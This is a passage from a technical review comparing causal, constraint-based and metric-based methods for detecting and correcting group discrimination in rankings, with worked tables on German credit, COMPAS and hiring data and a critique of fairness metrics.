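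Wu and colleagues prove that limiting the effects on scores also limits the effects on selection above a cut-off. This would be useful for direct discrimination in top-k selection, but one of the theorem's conditions is that A's average must be at least as high as B's in every profile, which is no longer true in the table after the repair.

### The German credit experiments

The experiments used 1,000 loan applicants from the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute and housing as the redlining attribute. Wu and colleagues kept only eight attributes because the dataset was small. They built two rankings from weighted sums, so they knew which kinds of discrimination were present in them, and made a third ranking by sorting applicants by credit amount.

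| Ranking | Discrimination built in | Direct effect | Indirect effect | First prefix failing FA\*IR | rKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | Direct and indirect | 0.231 | 0.055 | 3 | 0.590 |
| All except age | Indirect only | 0.026 | 0.061 | 5 | 0.346 |
| Credit amount | Unknown | 0.005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0.109 |

FDetect gave the right answers for the first two rankings, while the proportion-based tests could not separate direct from indirect discrimination. But FDetect estimated the direct effect in the second ranking at 0.026, when it should have been zero. That error is larger than the amounts by which the two indirect effects exceeded 0.05.

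For the credit-amount ranking, FDetect found no discrimination, while FA\*IR and rKL did. Nobody knows which result is right, although the paper treats the disagreement as a sign that proportions mislead. The disagreement with rKL also depends on a cut-off of 0.05, which Wu and colleagues chose because rKL does not define one.

They then compared FRank with FA\*IR and with a procedure by Yang and Stoyanovich that mixes the groups in fixed proportions.

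| Ranking | Method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | FRank | 0.050 | 0.050 | 24,602 |
| | FA\*IR | 0.077 | 0.066 | 13,882 |
| | Mixing | 0.234 | 0.064 | 11,150 |
| All except age | FRank | 0.029 | 0.050 | 5,851 |
| | FA\*IR | 0.022 | 0.061 | 231 |
| | Mixing | 0.246 | 0.060 | 19,483 |
| Credit amount | FRank | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0 |
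| | FA\*IR | 0.003 | 0.013 | 143 |
| | Mixing | 0.250 | 0.012 | 20,806 |

The last column is useful only for comparing methods, because the values the paper reports for its two distance measures differ by a factor of about three to four, which is more than their definitions allow.

FRank always met the threshold because the test uses the same effects that FRank limits. Where direct discrimination was strong, FRank changed the ranking more than either alternative. FA\*IR removed two-thirds of the direct effect there with a little over half as much change and without a causal graph, but it did not reduce the indirect effect. Lowering FRank's threshold from 0.05 to zero would have increased the distance by 77%, to 43,490.

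### Effects that data cannot determine

Some path effects cannot be calculated even when the graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the usual condition for calculating a path effect, which is that no path in the chosen set may start with the same arrow as a causal path outside the set.

Suppose race affects education, education affects where people can afford to live, and both education and postcode affect the score. An analyst might accept the path from race through education to the score but reject the one that continues through the postcode. Both paths start with the arrow from race to education, so removing only one would require a person to have two levels of education at once, one that determines the postcode and one that counts towards the score.

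Data still cannot always give an exact answer. Suppose 50% of B have degrees, and 80% of B would have had one as members of A. Then between 30% and 50% of B would have a degree only as members of A, but nobody can observe the same person in both groups to find the exact figure. Wu and colleagues had already derived bounds of this kind for yes-or-no decisions, but left rankings for future work.

*SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids the calculation by altering medical images so that, once the diagnosis is known, the image gives no further information about the patient's group. It proves that this is enough to remove the direct effect from a model's predictions.

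### Bounds on counterfactual measures

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates bounds for a wider range of measures and allows for hidden common causes. Its method finds the causal graphs that fit the data and discards those that contradict what is known about the subject. For each remaining graph, it samples many complete models that could have produced the data and calculates the measure in each. The reported interval is the middle 95% of the results.

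Sampling is possible because a hidden variable needs only a limited number of states to reproduce both the data and the measure. For example, 17 states are enough for four linked yes-or-no variables. In a simulation with 50,000 people, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. A spurious effect is a difference due to common causes, such as a birthplace related to both race and the score.

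Rho and colleagues then studied the chance of a COMPAS risk score above 5 out of 10. For people over 30, being under 30 instead would directly raise this chance by 3 to 45 percentage points. For race, the spurious effect was 23 to 28 points, and the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero.

The zeros arise because the graph has no causal path from race to the score. Yang and colleagues used a different graph for COMPAS data, in which race affects both prior arrests and the score. If nothing causes race, as Wu and colleagues assume for any protected attribute, the entire gap counts as its effect. The narrow interval for race therefore understates the uncertainty, because it covers only uncertainty within one graph and not uncertainty about which graph is right.

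### Partly known graphs

Data often show that two variables are linked without showing which one affects the other. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a prediction model that accounts for this uncertainty. The goal is interventional fairness, which means that the distribution of predictions would not change if everyone's group were set to a different value while any attributes accepted as legitimate were held fixed.

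The effect of such a change can be calculated if every link between the variables being set and the other variables has a known direction. If some directions are unknown, Zuo and colleagues list the possible ones, calculate the unfairness for each and penalise the average. In their experiments, this gave more accurate predictions than using only attributes that group membership cannot affect, which is the simplest way to guarantee fairness. The method does not cover effects along chosen paths, which FRank uses.

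If the effect is 0 in one possible graph and 10 in another, the average of 5 hides how serious the worst case is. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, penalises the worst case instead of the average. He also groups related variables into clusters and learns only the arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, use many plausible graphs to audit a model and report how much its measured fairness varies between them. All three methods assume there are no hidden common causes.

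The last two groups of results, on bounds and on partly known graphs, concern predictions or risk scores for individuals. A decision-maker could sort people by these predictions, but none of the papers tests its method on rankings.

### Causal ranking methods from 2025 and 2026

A brief literature search found only one causal method from 2025 or 2026 that looks for discrimination in an existing ranking, though there may be others. It also found related work with different aims. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) and *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* test how altering profiles changes rankings. *Rank-Learner* (2026) ranks people by how much they would benefit from a treatment, and *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) deals with bias in clicks.

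The one method is CONDOR, from *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026). Like FDetect, it does not need the original scores, but it avoids estimating them:

1. Measure how similar each pair of people is in their job-related features, their protected attributes and their places.
2. Remove the part of the last two that the job-related features explain.
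3. Measure the association that remains, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Redraw the protected attributes at random 1,000 times, in a way that fits the features but ignores the ranking. The p-value is the share of redraws with an association at least as strong as the real one.

A second test checks whether the protected attributes and the ranking are related, without removing anything. If they are related but the relation disappears once the features are taken into account, the influence is indirect. If the relation remains, there is direct influence.

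Ferrara and colleagues describe a fourth combination, no relation overall but one after step 2, as causally impossible. But it can happen when two effects cancel out. The discriminatory ranker in Wu and colleagues' example comes close to this, because its bonus for the favoured race offsets the other group's better marks. CONDOR's main test could still detect the bias, but an auditor who stopped after finding no overall relation would miss it.

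In tests with COMPAS and US census data, the researchers built rankings with a known amount of direct influence from the protected attribute. CONDOR detected this influence more reliably as it grew. When the researchers replaced the protected attribute with random noise, two of the three comparison methods falsely detected influence, but CONDOR did not.

CONDOR does not repair a ranking, and its results depend on which features the auditor can see. Outside auditors rarely have all the features a platform uses. If a missing feature is legitimate but differs between groups, its effect can look like direct discrimination.

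## How the families differ on groups, scores and the point of enforcement

CONDOR can check a ranking without the scores, but the auditor still needs everyone's protected attributes. Employers without the right data also can't use some of the methods that change a ranking. The table compares what the main methods require and what they guarantee.

| Method and family | Group labels needed for | Overlapping groups | Trust in the score | Acts on | Guarantee |
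|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR (constraint) | Each new candidate | No | Full within groups, limited between them | Finished ranking | No prefix has fewer protected candidates than chance could explain |
| Group limits (constraint) | Each new candidate | Yes | Limited between groups | Finished ranking | Limits hold in every prefix |
| DetGreedy (constraint) | Each new candidate | No | Full within groups, limited between them | Finished ranking | Minimums hold for up to three groups |
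| Reserved places (constraint) | Each new candidate | Yes | Full within groups, limited between them | Selection | The reserved number |
| Fair weights (constraint) | Choosing the weights | Yes | In the marks, but not in their weights | Formula | Limits hold for the pool used, if such weights exist |
| Exposure rules (metric) | Each new candidate | No | None between groups for equal exposure, full for proportional | Finished ranking | Target holds on average |
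| DELTR (metric) | Training, and new candidates if the model uses the label | No | Falls as γ rises | Training | None for new lists |
| Bonus points (metric) | Choosing the points, and each new candidate | Yes | Full within groups | Scores | None |
| CIF-Rank (causal) | Each new candidate | Yes | Full after correction | Scores | Counterfactual fairness, if the causal model is right |
| FRank (causal) | Everyone in the ranking | No | Full after correction | Scores estimated from places | Effects below a threshold, if the graph is right |
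| Predicting illness instead of cost (none) | Checking for bias | – | None in the old score | Training target | None |

### Who needs group labels

Methods that act before the ranking is finished can still require group labels. Bonus points and CIF-Rank change the scores before sorting, but both depend on each new candidate's group because they add points for some people and not for others. Any method that can give different scores to two people with identical marks requires their group labels, and errors in those labels carry over into the ranking, as they did in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues.

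Every method that allows overlapping groups has drawbacks in handling them. A ranking that meets limits on many overlapping groups can be too hard to compute, scoring weights that give a fair ranking may not exist, and bonus points don't guarantee a group any particular share of the selection. CIF-Rank can estimate a separate effect for Black women only if the data include enough of them.

### Where the score still counts

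Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for identifying what a method assumes about the score. A method that includes the candidates' utility in its definition of fairness, as proportional exposure does, leans towards "what you see is what you get", while one that leaves utility out, as equal exposure does, leans towards "we are all equal".

The rule works less well for CIF-Rank, which the same researchers list under "we are all equal". CIF-Rank's position between the two views depends on which mediators the committee accepts as legitimate.

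Most of the methods can override the score's comparisons between groups but keep its order within each group. They would therefore give B's places to B1 and B2 even if the test had understated B3's ability more than theirs. Fair weights and a new training target can change the order within a group, as can CIF-Rank when the estimated effect varies with something like age. A committee that suspects errors within groups needs one of these methods or a better score.

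### What a guarantee covers

Constraint-based re-rankers give guarantees about each list they produce, whereas methods that act before the ranking is produced usually give guarantees only about the data used to set them up. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* describes its training method as having a theoretical guarantee for fairness in the top K, but its proof does not ensure a fair result. Exposure rules also act on the finished ranking, but they meet their target only on average.

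### Family and stage are separate choices

Constraints usually apply to a finished ranking, but fair-weight methods meet the same kind of limit by choosing the weights in the scoring formula. Singh and Joachims impose exposure, a metric, as a constraint on a lottery over rankings, while DELTR adds a similar measure to its training loss. In the DELTR experiments, Zehlike and colleagues used FA\*IR in one test to reorder the training data before a model learned from them, and in another to reorder the model's output.

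Developers can also combine stages. Singh and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Gorantla and others that trains a scoring model to account for the later re-ranking. They also note that some re-rankers are designed to meet a fixed standard of fairness instead of letting the user choose a trade-off.

### The same four people for different reasons

The next table shows whom each method selects from the ten applicants.

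| Method and setting | Selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | A1, A2, A3, A4 | They have the highest scores |
| FA\*IR, 50% target | A1, A2, A3, B1 | A fair coin would rarely give B none of four places |
| DetGreedy, 50% target | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B is half of the pool |
| Two reserved places | A1, A2, B1, B2 | The committee thinks the scores understate B's ability |
| Equal exposure by coin toss | A1, A2, B1, B2 | Both groups should get equal attention |
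| DELTR, γ = 50 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | Unequal exposure adds to the training loss |
| Coursework weight above 0.75 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B does well in coursework |
| Bonus of 15 points | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B was underrepresented without it |
| CIF-Rank, all 16 points unfair | A1, A2, B1, B2 | Group membership lowered B's scores |
| CIF-Rank, 5 points unfair | A1, A2, A3, B1 | Experience justifies the other 11 points |
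| CIF-Rank, no points unfair | A1, A2, A3, A4 | Experience justifies the whole gap |

Seven methods select the same four people, but their selections can differ if the pool changes. Suppose B3, B4 and B5 withdraw, and DetGreedy's target follows B's share of the pool. B now makes up two of seven applicants, so its minimum for four places falls to one. DetGreedy then selects A1, A2, A3 and B1, and B2 loses a place even though nobody's score has changed. With a 15-point bonus, B2 still ranks ahead of A3 and keeps the place.

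CIF-Rank's three rows differ only in how much of the gap between the groups the committee considers unfair. In this example, that one assumption within a single family matters as much as the choice between the plain ranking and a strict quota.

### Tests on the same data

Few studies have run methods from different families on the same data. Three compare FRank, DELTR and bonus points, respectively, with FA\*IR, and a fourth, by Olulana and colleagues, compares DELTR with DetConstSort. FRank, DELTR and bonus points each did better than FA\*IR on the kind of fairness they were designed to improve, but the researchers who proposed each method also designed its test.

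Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024) compared methods from all three families in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*. They tested CIF-Rank, FA\*IR and two methods that rewrite the training data to reduce a measure of unfairness, LFR and iFair. LFR replaces each person's record with a blend of typical profiles, chosen so that both groups are equally likely to match each profile. iFair is designed to keep people with similar qualifications similar after the rewriting, whatever their group.

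The data were online biographies from 28 occupations and XING profiles for 44 job titles. Only FA\*IR used the sex of new candidates. The table shows the average share of the underrepresented sex in the top ten.

| Method | Share, XING | NDCG, XING | Share, biographies | NDCG, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30% | 0.57 | 20% | 0.86 |
| CIF-Rank | 32% | 0.79 | 22% | 0.93 |
| LFR | 32% | 0.70 | 26% | 0.77 |
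| iFair | 30% | 0.97 | 27% | 0.52 |
| FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 38% | 0.98 | 33% | 0.98 |
| FA\*IR, p = 0.9 | 38% | 0.93 | 77% | 0.90 |

In the biographies, FA\*IR raised the underrepresented sex's share in every occupation. LFR did so in 20 of the 28, iFair in 17 and CIF-Rank in 13, but each of these three lowered the share in seven or eight others. This is strong evidence that a re-ranker with labels controls group shares more reliably than corrected training data. With p = 0.9, however, FA\*IR reversed the imbalance. This did not happen with the XING data, probably because each test list had only about 16 people and underrepresented candidates ran out.

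The NDCG figures are harder to interpret. On average, FA\*IR moved less than one extra person into each XING top ten, which could hardly raise NDCG from 0.57 to 0.98. The researchers may have applied it to the original scores instead of the model's predictions, in which case its accuracy can't be compared with that of the other methods. CIF-Rank was also at a disadvantage because the test left new candidates' data uncorrected. In some occupations, the bias it had estimated from the training data ran in the opposite direction in the test data.

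*Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2026), a later study by the same team, compared causal and metric-based methods applied to the training data. The groups were combinations of attributes such as race and sex. On US medical survey data with two attributes, the most disadvantaged group made up 17% of the top 100 without correction, 16% with CIF-Rank (causal) and 22% with iFair (metric-based). NDCG was 0.75, 0.30 and 0.76, respectively. In the COMPAS data, the most disadvantaged group's share of the top 500 was 10% without correction, 11% with CIF-Rank and 15% with iFair. CIF-Rank took less than two seconds to train, while iFair took about 4 to 20 minutes.

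CIF-Rank did poorly here, but the test relied on scores that a causal method treats as biased. The study measured NDCG against the original scores, and one of its fairness measures took its target shares from the people who scored above a threshold. Neither measure can show whether CIF-Rank came closer to an unbiased ranking.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know the true order. *Fair Pairs* (2024) reconstructed rankings from 500 rounds of simulated comparisons between pairs of people. Re-ranking with FA\*IR made the results more accurate overall, and the best combination beat Fairness-Aware PageRank, which builds group fairness into the reconstruction. EPIRA, which re-ranks to correct exposure with as few swaps as possible, reduced neither the overall error nor the difference in error between groups, so a method can improve exposure without moving people closer to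 their true positions.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *FairDiverse* that such comparisons are rare because researchers use different metrics, data and settings, which prevents consistent comparison of published results. Their toolkit brings together 28 fairness and diversity algorithms to help with this. But its search examples run CIF-Rank, LFR and iFair on COMPAS and the re-rankers on web pages, so they do not compare the two kinds of method directly.

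### When metrics disagree

The choice of metric can decide which method scores best in a comparison. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues tested 11 metrics against 13 properties that a good metric might have. Six properties apply to any ranking, four to rankings of a whole population and three to rankings of a small part of it. The table covers eight of these properties for three kinds of metric. Pairwise parity takes pairs with one person from each group and compares how often each group's member ranks higher.

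| Property | rKL | Difference in exposure | Pairwise parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which group is worse off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has fixed limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always improves when a protected candidate passes someone no better | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always gives more weight to swaps near the top | No | Yes | No |
| Treats random orders as fair on average | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the same extreme values for any list length | No | No | Yes |
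| Has the same extreme values for any group sizes | No | No | Yes |
| Penalises equally extreme treatment of either group equally | No | No | Yes |

rKL fails even the test of weighting the top, despite its discount, because it ignores any swap that doesn't cross a cut-off. The exposure metrics meet all three properties for partial rankings and rKL meets none, while pairwise parity does not apply to them.

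No metric needs every property, and some properties conflict. For example, a metric that shows which group is worse off must have values on both sides of the fair one, so it doesn't suit use as a training loss, where the fair value must be the lowest or highest possible.

Small groups are a particular problem for metrics that compare average exposure. If a list has nine members of A and one of B, the difference in average exposure is 0.18 when the member of B is last and 0.61 when that person is first. The first list therefore appears much closer to fair, although each list favours one group as much as possible. Schumacher and colleagues warn that such metrics can hide discrimination against minorities.

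A change can also make a ranking fairer by one metric but not by another. The table uses rKL, with a cut-off after every second place, to compare strict alternation among the ten applicants with a ranking that moves B2 and B3 up.

| Ranking | rKL | A's exposure minus B's | Mixed pairs in which B ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3, A4, B4, A5, B5 | 0 | 0.100 | 40% |
| A1, B1, B2, B3, A2, A3, A4, B4, A5, B5 | 0.06 | 0.042 | 52% |

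The change makes a perfectly fair ranking unfair by rKL, because B now has three of the first four places. It removes more than half of A's advantage by exposure, and shifts the advantage to B by pairwise parity. Each metric works as designed, so a committee has to decide whether it cares about shares of top places, attention or pairwise comparisons before it tests any method.

Even a single metric can give opposite results, depending on its settings. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) measures inequality with the generalized entropy index, which has a parameter that controls which part of the distribution counts most. Changing this parameter reversed which of two recommendation methods looked fairer, including in comparisons between training methods and re-rankers. Most of these reversals recurred in repeat experiments, so random variation does not explain them.

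### What happens after the ranking

Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, argue that the field focuses too narrowly on people's positions in a single list. They say a fair list may not produce fair results, for example if employers discriminate against people on it. Zehlike, one of the co-authors, helped to develop FA\*IR and DELTR.

Time is one of their main concerns, because an item that gets early clicks may look more relevant, rank higher next time and get still more clicks. A small seller who misses this early attention may go out of business before a later ranking can make up for it. Items also get attention from other parts of a website. If "similar items" boxes favour one group's products, equal exposure in the main list does not give both groups equal exposure overall.

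People also respond to the rules. If a platform guarantees every listing some exposure, a seller can get more by posting duplicates. Test-optional admissions help applicants who couldn't take a test, but also let others hide poor results. If a scoring formula is published, a coursework weight above 0.75 would encourage applicants to neglect the test, and a bonus would give people a reason to claim a disadvantage. Some responses are good, as a restaurant may improve its food to rank higher, but Patro and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell good responses from bad ones.

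They also stress uncertainty about relevance, group labels and the attention each position in the ranking receives. This uncertainty can be greater for some people than for others. For example, a platform may have years of records on established sellers and almost none on new ones. They recommend studying long-term effects with simulations and models of people's behaviour, but researchers outside the companies often lack the data to make these realistic.

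The metric-based methods address this critique most directly. Patro and colleagues themselves name the amortised fairness of Biega and colleagues as an exception to the focus on single lists. They also cite work by Ge and others that adjusts recommendations as items move between popularity groups. *Beyond Exposure* addresses a different part of the critique by distributing estimated income instead of attention. Amortisation still relies on the platform making up for lost attention later, which does not help a seller who has already closed.

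Among constraint-based approaches, Mehrotra and Vishnoi allow for uncertain group labels, and research on the Rooney Rule considers whether reserved places could weaken interviewers' bias over time. In the causal family, CIF-Rank and FRank correct one set of scores or one ranking, and neither models how people respond afterwards. However, Patro and colleagues suggest using causal models to study the effects of fair rankings. They also cite a theoretical analysis of strategic behaviour by Liu and others, which shows that if some people need more effort than others to improve their scores, the resulting ranking can become less equal.
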